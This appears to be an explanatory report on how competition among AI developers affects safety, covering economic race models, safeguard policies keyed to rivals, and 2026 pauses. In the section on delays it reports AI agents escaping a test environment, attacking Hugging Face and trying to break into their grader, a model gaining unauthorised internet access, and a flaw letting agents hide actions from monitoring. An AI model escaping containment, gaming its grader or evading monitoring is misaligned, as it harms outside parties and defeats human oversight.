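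Each of the three developers chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes later models less dangerous, so a slower developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance, compared with one in three if all three are level.

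The developers go faster than is good for them as a group for two reasons. Each hopes to win the prize from the others, and each counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, because the rest of the loss falls on its rivals.

To see how the two reasons combine, consider a delay of one month. It costs a developer 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because profits arrive later, and another 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning falls. It will therefore accept the delay only if its share of the reduction in risk is worth at least 2.75 per cent. Since it counts only a third of that reduction, the full reduction must be three times as large, about 8.3 per cent. With *N* developers, the required reduction is

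*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The reduction is in cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over time. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*).

Under a common rule, all three would move at the same pace, so none would get ahead or fall behind. They would count all of the risk, and a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough to justify another month.

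| Situation | Reduction required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the risk it adds, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
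| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The contest for the prize and the developers' failure to count all the risk they add both raise the danger, and the share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the difference between the race and the common rule. If the developers first count all the risk they add, the probability falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. Neither order is more correct, because each cause increases the effect of the other.

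If the probability of catastrophe in a race at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the difference when it is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second. The average is 44 per cent, so the uncounted risk is on average the larger cause.

In the baseline, the takeoff period would last about 28 months with two developers, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53 per cent. With four or five developers, the period would last under 15 months and the probability would be 81 per cent.

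One developer's restraint achieves less than one might hope from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If it alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals might even speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

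Requiring more safety work reduces the risk, but developers respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If each developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 54 per cent in a race, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same requirement. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

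### What the 18 and 69 months depend on

Gan assumed the 18 months, taking that figure and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The finding that the contest explains most of the hurry therefore follows largely from the assumed speed. If real developers have other reasons to hurry, such as investors' impatience, the model attributes their effect to the contest.

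This method fails for some plausible inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the developers would not choose the assumed speed at any strength of contest. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of this probability are 5 to 10 per cent, though these estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

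The common rule is also extreme, as it would hold capability research to less than a thousandth of computing power for nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47 per cent. The rule maximises the developers' joint profits, which exclude customers' losses from waiting longer for better AI and the harm to everyone outside the industry. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

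### When fear of a common disaster makes firms stop

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and keep to it, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop for good. Continued development becomes more dangerous as the leading firm advances the technology. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built.

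A firm weighs the extra profit from going further against the risk of losing everything. Suppose another year of development would permanently raise its profits by 20 per cent. If the year carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, its expected profits rise to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times their present level, so it continues. If the risk is 30 per cent, they fall to 0.84 times that level, so it stops. More precisely, with its rival's technology held fixed, the firm stops once

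∂log *π*/∂*t* ≤ *λ*(*t*),

where *π* is its profit, *t* is how far it has developed the technology and *λ* is the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur.

Competition increases the gain from further development, because a more advanced product also takes business from the rival. With the settings of one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43. Two equally advanced rivals might continue until it reached 0.8. If they can see each other perfectly, they will go no further, because each knows at that point that if it stops, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

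Stopping first is much less attractive if the rival is slow to notice. The firm that stops falls behind, and its rival keeps adding to the danger until it notices. If the hazard is 20 per cent a year, the chance that disaster comes before the rival notices is 29 per cent when noticing takes two years on average, and under 2 per cent when it takes a month. If detection is slow enough, both firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain in the model.

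Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh found that if this suspicion is strong, two rational firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped usually helps, but with moderate trust it can make a firm less willing to stop first, because the firm may prefer to wait and see what its rival does.

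Stopping for good is a drastic step, and real firms can slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of their top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. What the two firms do depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead from the point where capability and safety are level:

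| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race; they cannot keep pace with safety research indefinitely |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace is an equilibrium; racing whatever happens is not |

The lower limit comes from comparing both firms racing with both holding back. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival races anyway, so that it would also fall behind if it held back. Between the two limits, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring this about alone if it expects the other to race.

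If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

In this model, a moderate danger can be worse than a large one, because firms that would hold back from a large danger may race ahead despite a moderate one. The firms in the model consider only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about harm to the rest of society.

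Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can see its rival's models only when they are released, some time after they were built. A firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can build a lead during that delay, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can therefore hold back only if the delay is short enough, but if the danger is high enough, they can hold back regardless of the delay.

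This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, so a team can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to make their own restraint depend on their rivals'.

People may also respond to danger differently from the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants often chose unsafe development even when the private risk could reach 90 per cent.

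### Waiting for a rival to test the product

Competition can also make firms more hesitant to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. The first to release gains a larger market share. Releasing a product reveals whether it is unsafe, in which case the firm can withdraw it. The two products may share the same flaws because developers use similar methods.

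If private tests are accurate, the firms learn little from an early release, but the advantage of being first may still lead both to release too soon. If tests are poor and the products are very similar, each firm may instead wait for the other to discover the flaws at its own expense. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profits, but this is not necessarily bad for the public, because when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best in the model if neither firm releases early.

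Liability can correct some of the bad incentives. Suppose a safe product would earn a firm $1 billion and give its customers benefits worth another $3 billion. The firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it has the right incentive if it also pays for a quarter of any harm. That would be enough for a monopolist, but two competitors may still release too early because each also gains by taking customers from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation where the advantage of being first is large.

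### When accidents cost a firm its own money

The result changes if safety gives a firm an advantage over its competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a provider that rents out a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, it damages the agency's reputation, not the provider's. Both the agency and the provider can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

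For the agencies, safety works like any other way of cutting costs. Suppose two agencies offer similar services (0.8 on the model's similarity scale from 0 to 1), and each has costs of 0.50 per unit, including the cost of accidents, and a profit of 31.9. If one spends money on safety and lowers its costs to 0.45, the model implies that its profit, before subtracting that spending, rises to 43.4, while its competitor's falls to 27.8. The improvement is worth 11.5 to the agency that makes it but only 7.4 to the two together, because the competitor loses 4.1. An agency might therefore pay 10 for an improvement that a merged company would reject.

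Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the provider may invest too little. For example, if better safety training costs 5 and is worth 7.4 to the agencies, but the provider can recover only half of that value, 3.7, in higher fees, it will not pay for the training. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a very strict one may reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market.

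The model covers frequent, minor failures such as offensive replies or bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also has only one provider, so it does not show how competition between AI developers would affect their spending on safety.

### Assumptions that reverse the effect of competition

The number of rivals matters less in these models than what a firm gains by moving ahead of them. Gan shows this with an idealised form of open source, in which every developer immediately publishes what it learns about making AI more capable. Each developer's research then advances all of them equally, so none can get ahead. Three developers would slow to the pace of the common rule, even though there are still three of them. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

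Even the harm from adding developers depends on an assumption about how much danger each one adds. In the main version of Gan's model, three developers working at a given pace create the same total danger as two, so each is responsible for a smaller share of it. If each new developer instead adds as much danger as an existing one, each still takes into account the same share of the risk it creates, and the pressure to race peaks at three developers and then declines. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

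For a race to be more dangerous than coordination, slowing down must also make AI safer. In Gan's model it does so only because safety research continues in the meantime. If developers learned nothing from that research, a slower pace would expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development. How much a month of research improves safety is an empirical question, and none of these economic models measures it.

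The effect of competition on safety depends most on who bears the harm. An AI developer may sell a chatbot whose everyday failures drive customers away while also racing to build a more powerful system whose failure would harm everyone. Competition could then make the developer spend more on preventing bad advice and less on preventing a catastrophe. Measuring only its total safety budget, or only how well its chatbot behaves, would not reveal whether competition had made it safer.

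## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

In the economic models, firms may race or hold back, depending on what they expect their competitors to do. AI developers have done some of both. Several have policies that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. But in 2026, several delayed training or releases even though competitors were close behind. The evidence comes from company documents, executives' statements and news reports. None of it compares developers under strong competition with similar ones under weak competition, so it cannot show how these companies would have behaved with fewer rivals.

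### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Large AI developers publish safety policies, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to how much a model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

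| Company and date of policy | How other companies' models can matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor's dangerous model lacks comparable ones. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and not add meaningfully to the overall risk. |
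| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critically dangerous only if a threat could not be carried out without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including freely downloadable models. |
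| Amazon, February 2025 | It asks whether a model helps attackers materially more than public research or existing tools do. |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a much narrower exception in its 2023 policy. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It widened the exception in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such exception in their first policies, but both added one in 2025. Google DeepMind has since deleted a sentence that made its own precautions depend on whether others adopted similar ones, so the policies have not all moved in one direction.

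Anthropic and OpenAI justify their exceptions by arguing that if a dangerous model is already available without good safeguards, strict safeguards on another model do little to protect the public. Anthropic also promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would press the US government to regulate. No company's policy lists fear of falling behind as a reason, though Williams and colleagues think it may be one.

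Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In this respect, it resembles the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

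### Why copying a careless competitor can add to the risk

Before a company relaxes its safeguards on these grounds, it has to establish that the competitor's model is equally dangerous, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would hardly change the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic could not tell whether even its own Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Judging a competitor's model is harder, because companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

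Even a correct comparison can lead to more harm, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users, and its chatbot's medical advice seriously harms one in a million of them each year. A careful company has 90 million users and harms one in 10 million. Together they harm 19 people a year. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match its competitor's, the total rises to 100.

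The argument for matching a competitor is stronger when the danger is deliberate misuse than when it is developers losing control of a model, since a terrorist needs only one model that will help. But the terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find that model hard to use, or may get more help from two models than from one. With loss of control, each additional unsafe model adds another chance of it happening. If two models each carry an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of losing control of at least one is nearly 2 per cent.

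Small changes can also accumulate. If six companies in turn each accept a 10 per cent increase in the total risk, that risk ends up 77 per cent higher, although each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. Meta's definition has a similar problem. Read literally, it implies that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critically dangerous, because an attacker could have used the other one. Williams and colleagues point out that some courts reject this kind of reasoning. If someone becomes ill after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease, these courts would hold every mine's owner liable, even though no single owner could have prevented the disease.

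These policies are good evidence that companies want the freedom to respond to competitors' safeguards, but weak evidence that competition has already lowered safety. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using its exception. They also note that strict safeguards can help a company compete, for example by attracting customers and staff.

### Training and releases delayed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lost control of about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) when they escaped from a closed test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading their test.

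In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), were the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays. It estimated that closer monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

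The tighter security did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after its agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws for the company to fix, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

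Companies also held back products. Reuters reported that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did not reliably keep within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

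Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

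Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay in training "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of it. But a delay sets the company back little if it can use the time for work it would have had to do anyway, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the six weeks such work would fill.

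### Incidents, reputation, regulators or rivals

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses, since each followed an escape by its own agents. The escapes also threatened OpenAI itself. Agents that can get around a company's security may damage its systems or expose it to legal claims from the people they attack, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company has reason to prevent such losses even if it ignores harm to everyone else. Similarly, Anthropic delayed partly to protect its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A thief could misuse the model, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property.

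An incident at one company can also make others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) advises every leading AI company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. American nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by inspecting each other's plants, but each AI developer mostly decided for itself what to change.

Reputation may matter more with employees than with customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses recruitment to spread safer practices. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Employees here put pressure on companies as customers do when they leave unsafe firms, and this may work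 better because engineers can judge safety practices that users never see. However, Amodei gives no figures, and he acknowledges that staying ahead, which makes Anthropic's example more influential, also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice influenced their choice.

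The prospect of regulation could also have encouraged restraint. In June the US president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release. A company that expects an official review loses less by delaying a release to do its own tests. But the White House had chosen a lighter approach by the end of September, and Anthropic still announced its delay in November, so the prospect of federal regulation probably does not fully explain the restraint.

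A company also gives up less by slowing down if its competitors slow down too. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement. Not every company slowed down, and that same month PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so a pause by all its competitors can hardly explain why Anthropic delayed its training.

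We cannot separate these explanations because there are so few companies and so much changed within a few months. The delays do show that restraint is possible under strong competition. Competition may still have had an effect, because the companies might have paused earlier or for longer without it.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause AI development together, in a proposal by its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro (Quartz, 2026). In July senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development (Shorouk News, *دعوى قضائية*, 2026).

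Amodei's September essay argued for "pacing", by which he meant giving safety work time to keep up, without halting progress. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
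- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support where the law requires it.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model protects the public from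 its misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

The companies' pauses show that they can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and six weeks is about an eighth of a year. A company that stopped alone for a year could fall far behind its competitors, which would continue to create most of the danger. Amodei therefore rejects a full pause. He argues that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely.

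American competition law makes joint action difficult. The law firm Holland & Knight says a court could treat an agreement to pace AI development as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. On 18 September, four people who subscribe to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety but object to companies arranging this among themselves, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, 2026).

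Their concern is reasonable, because an agreement to delay new models might reduce danger while also protecting the companies' profits. Customers would wait longer for better products whatever the companies' motive, so a court could not tell from the delay alone why they had agreed to it. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption from competition law to start work on safety. That is true of safeguards and evaluators, which each company can adopt by itself, but not of a common limit on speed.

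### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

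The accord creates no new law. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, as New York's drivers choose their emissions-testing stations. Auditors who depend on AI companies for business might become lenient too, unless they also need to maintain a good reputation with someone who wants strict audits.

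The accord also lets each company set its own pace of development, so Gan expects it to have little effect on the race. It states that turning these commitments into law may make sense later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A government task force announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

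In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would go further than the accord. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

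### Who gains from a slower race

AI companies that call for slower development may also profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on how fast all companies develop AI could protect its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that established companies with large legal departments would end up writing rules that keep others out.

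Companies that stay silent or oppose a slowdown have interests too, since a firm that is behind has to keep working at full speed to catch up. An argument for joint pacing can be self-interested and still be right, because a common rule can both benefit the firms and reduce the danger, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Actions that require a company to give something up are more convincing than essays, if someone can check them.

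Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its security is good enough. The critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something. In October, before its shares began trading, the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. It listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet cost it much in sales.

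Embedded evaluators could settle such questions. Under Amodei's plan, they may publish their main findings without the company editing them, according to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*. In an early review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. Zvi wrote in December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

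## Which mechanisms carry over to AI developers

We can't infer from the pauses of 2026 how careful AI developers would be with fewer rivals, so we check instead whether the conditions that made competition harmful or helpful in other industries also hold for these companies. Much of the new information comes from Anthropic's prospectus, a description of its business and risks that it had to publish for investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

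Nearly a third of the prospectus is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though an expert on share offerings told CBS that long lists of risks are common. A company has legal reasons to mention every danger it can think of, so the list shows what Anthropic considers possible, not what it considers likely. The financial and customer figures are more useful, but they describe only one company.

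### Less to lose from failure

Banks gambled when competition had made their future profits too small to be worth protecting. Anthropic's expected profits are very large. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts its revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion. At that pace, the valuation equaled about 34 years of revenue, so nearly all the company's value lies in profits it has yet to earn. Anthropic needs no charter to operate, but these expected profits work like a bank's charter value and should make its owners cautious.

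Anthropic's founders can also be patient, which the charter-value argument requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Impatient shareholders would therefore find it hard to replace them.

But even a company worth $1.5 trillion can do more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a disaster would cause $6 trillion of harm to other people and bankrupt the company. A precaution that cuts the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves the public $6 billion on average, but it saves the owners only $1.5 billion. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the owners have no financial reason to take it. Courts cannot correct this incentive, because limited liability protects the owners once the company's money runs out. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy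 groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

An insurer could charge a company more for taking more risk, which, in Matutes and Vives's model of banks, removes much of the temptation to take risks. AI developers may have no such insurer. Anthropic told investors that it might not find insurance for some AI risks at any reasonable price, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. AI developers also have no common fund like the one through which nuclear operators must pay for each other's accidents.

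AI developers' lack of insurance at least avoids the moral hazard that deposit insurance creates for banks. An uninsured developer has to pay for any accident small enough for it to survive, so it has good reason to prevent accidents of that size.

The comparison with banks has a bigger weakness. In the earlier bank example, a prudent bank was certain to keep its charter. At a margin of 3, prudence was worth 3 + 27 = 30, where 27 is the present value of still being in business next year, and the gamble was worth 29.7. An AI developer has no such certainty, because a rival may overtake it while it is being careful. Let *q* be the extra chance that a year of prudence allows a faster rival to take its whole business, and suppose that a firm which survives the year is worth 30, as before. Prudence is then worth

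3 + 27(1 − *q*) = 30 − 27*q*,

which is less than 29.7 once *q* exceeds 0.3/27, or about 1.1 per cent. If the rival would take only half of the firm's future value, the threshold doubles to 2.2 per cent.

A more valuable firm can tolerate a higher *q*. In the same example, the threshold rises from 6.1 per cent at a margin of 6 to 10.1 per cent at a margin of 30, but it never exceeds 11.1 per cent, however profitable the firm becomes. When a firm's future is worth far more than the extra profit from one gamble, its owners care mainly about which choice is less likely to lose that future. The gamble loses it one time in ten, so even the most valuable firm will gamble if caution loses it noticeably more often than that.

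Nobody has measured *q* for an AI developer, but it is probably small for a delay of a few weeks and large for a delay of a year. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that stopped releasing models could therefore lose most of its sales quickly.

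Fear of a disaster that would ruin everyone is a different kind of restraint. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. But as in the economic models, this fear restrains a company only to the extent that its own caution would reduce the danger.

The mechanism therefore partly carries over. AI developers, like banks, can leave other people to bear much of a large loss. Unlike struggling banks, they have a great deal to lose, but this makes them cautious only if they are more likely to lose it through recklessness than through caution.

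### Less money for safety

Rose found that low profits were associated with more accidents mainly at small airlines, perhaps because large ones could raise money more easily in a bad year. The largest AI developers have had little trouble raising money. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its share offering then raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

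Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) explains that most of the loss came from bonds that investors could convert into Anthropic shares, which rose in value because investors thought the shares were worth more. The company had not spent that money, so this part of the loss is not a sign of the financial trouble that a failing airline faces.

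The best argument that money could become scarce is that Anthropic's costs are fixed while its prices are falling. TechCentral.ie reports that since late 2025 the company has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business performs. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the total at $475 billion over ten years. Mowshowitz puts it at about $800 billion, though that figure may include contracts Anthropic could still cancel. The research firm Morningstar reports that the price of the same amount of AI work, at the same level of performance, has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024.

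If Anthropic paid its $417 billion computing bill evenly over ten years, it would owe about $42 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, is enough to cover that. If sales halved, the computing bill alone would exceed revenue, though the company could pay it for five years from its cash, a reserve that a weak airline doesn't have. Total spending on AI has also kept growing because customers use much more of it as it gets cheaper.

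Computing power is probably a tighter limit on safety work than cash at present. A chip running a safety test can't serve customers or train a new model, and OpenAI's closer monitoring of its agents took a fifth more computing power. Even a company with plenty of money to pay for safety work may be reluctant to give up chips that could help it stay ahead.

So this mechanism hardly applies to the richest developers today. Google and Meta, for example, can support their AI work with profits from advertising. The mechanism may apply to smaller developers, as it did among airlines. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a developer that competes on price and has no other business is more like a small airline. If investors lost confidence in AI generally, several large companies could also have to cut costs at once.

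### Customers leaving unsafe firms

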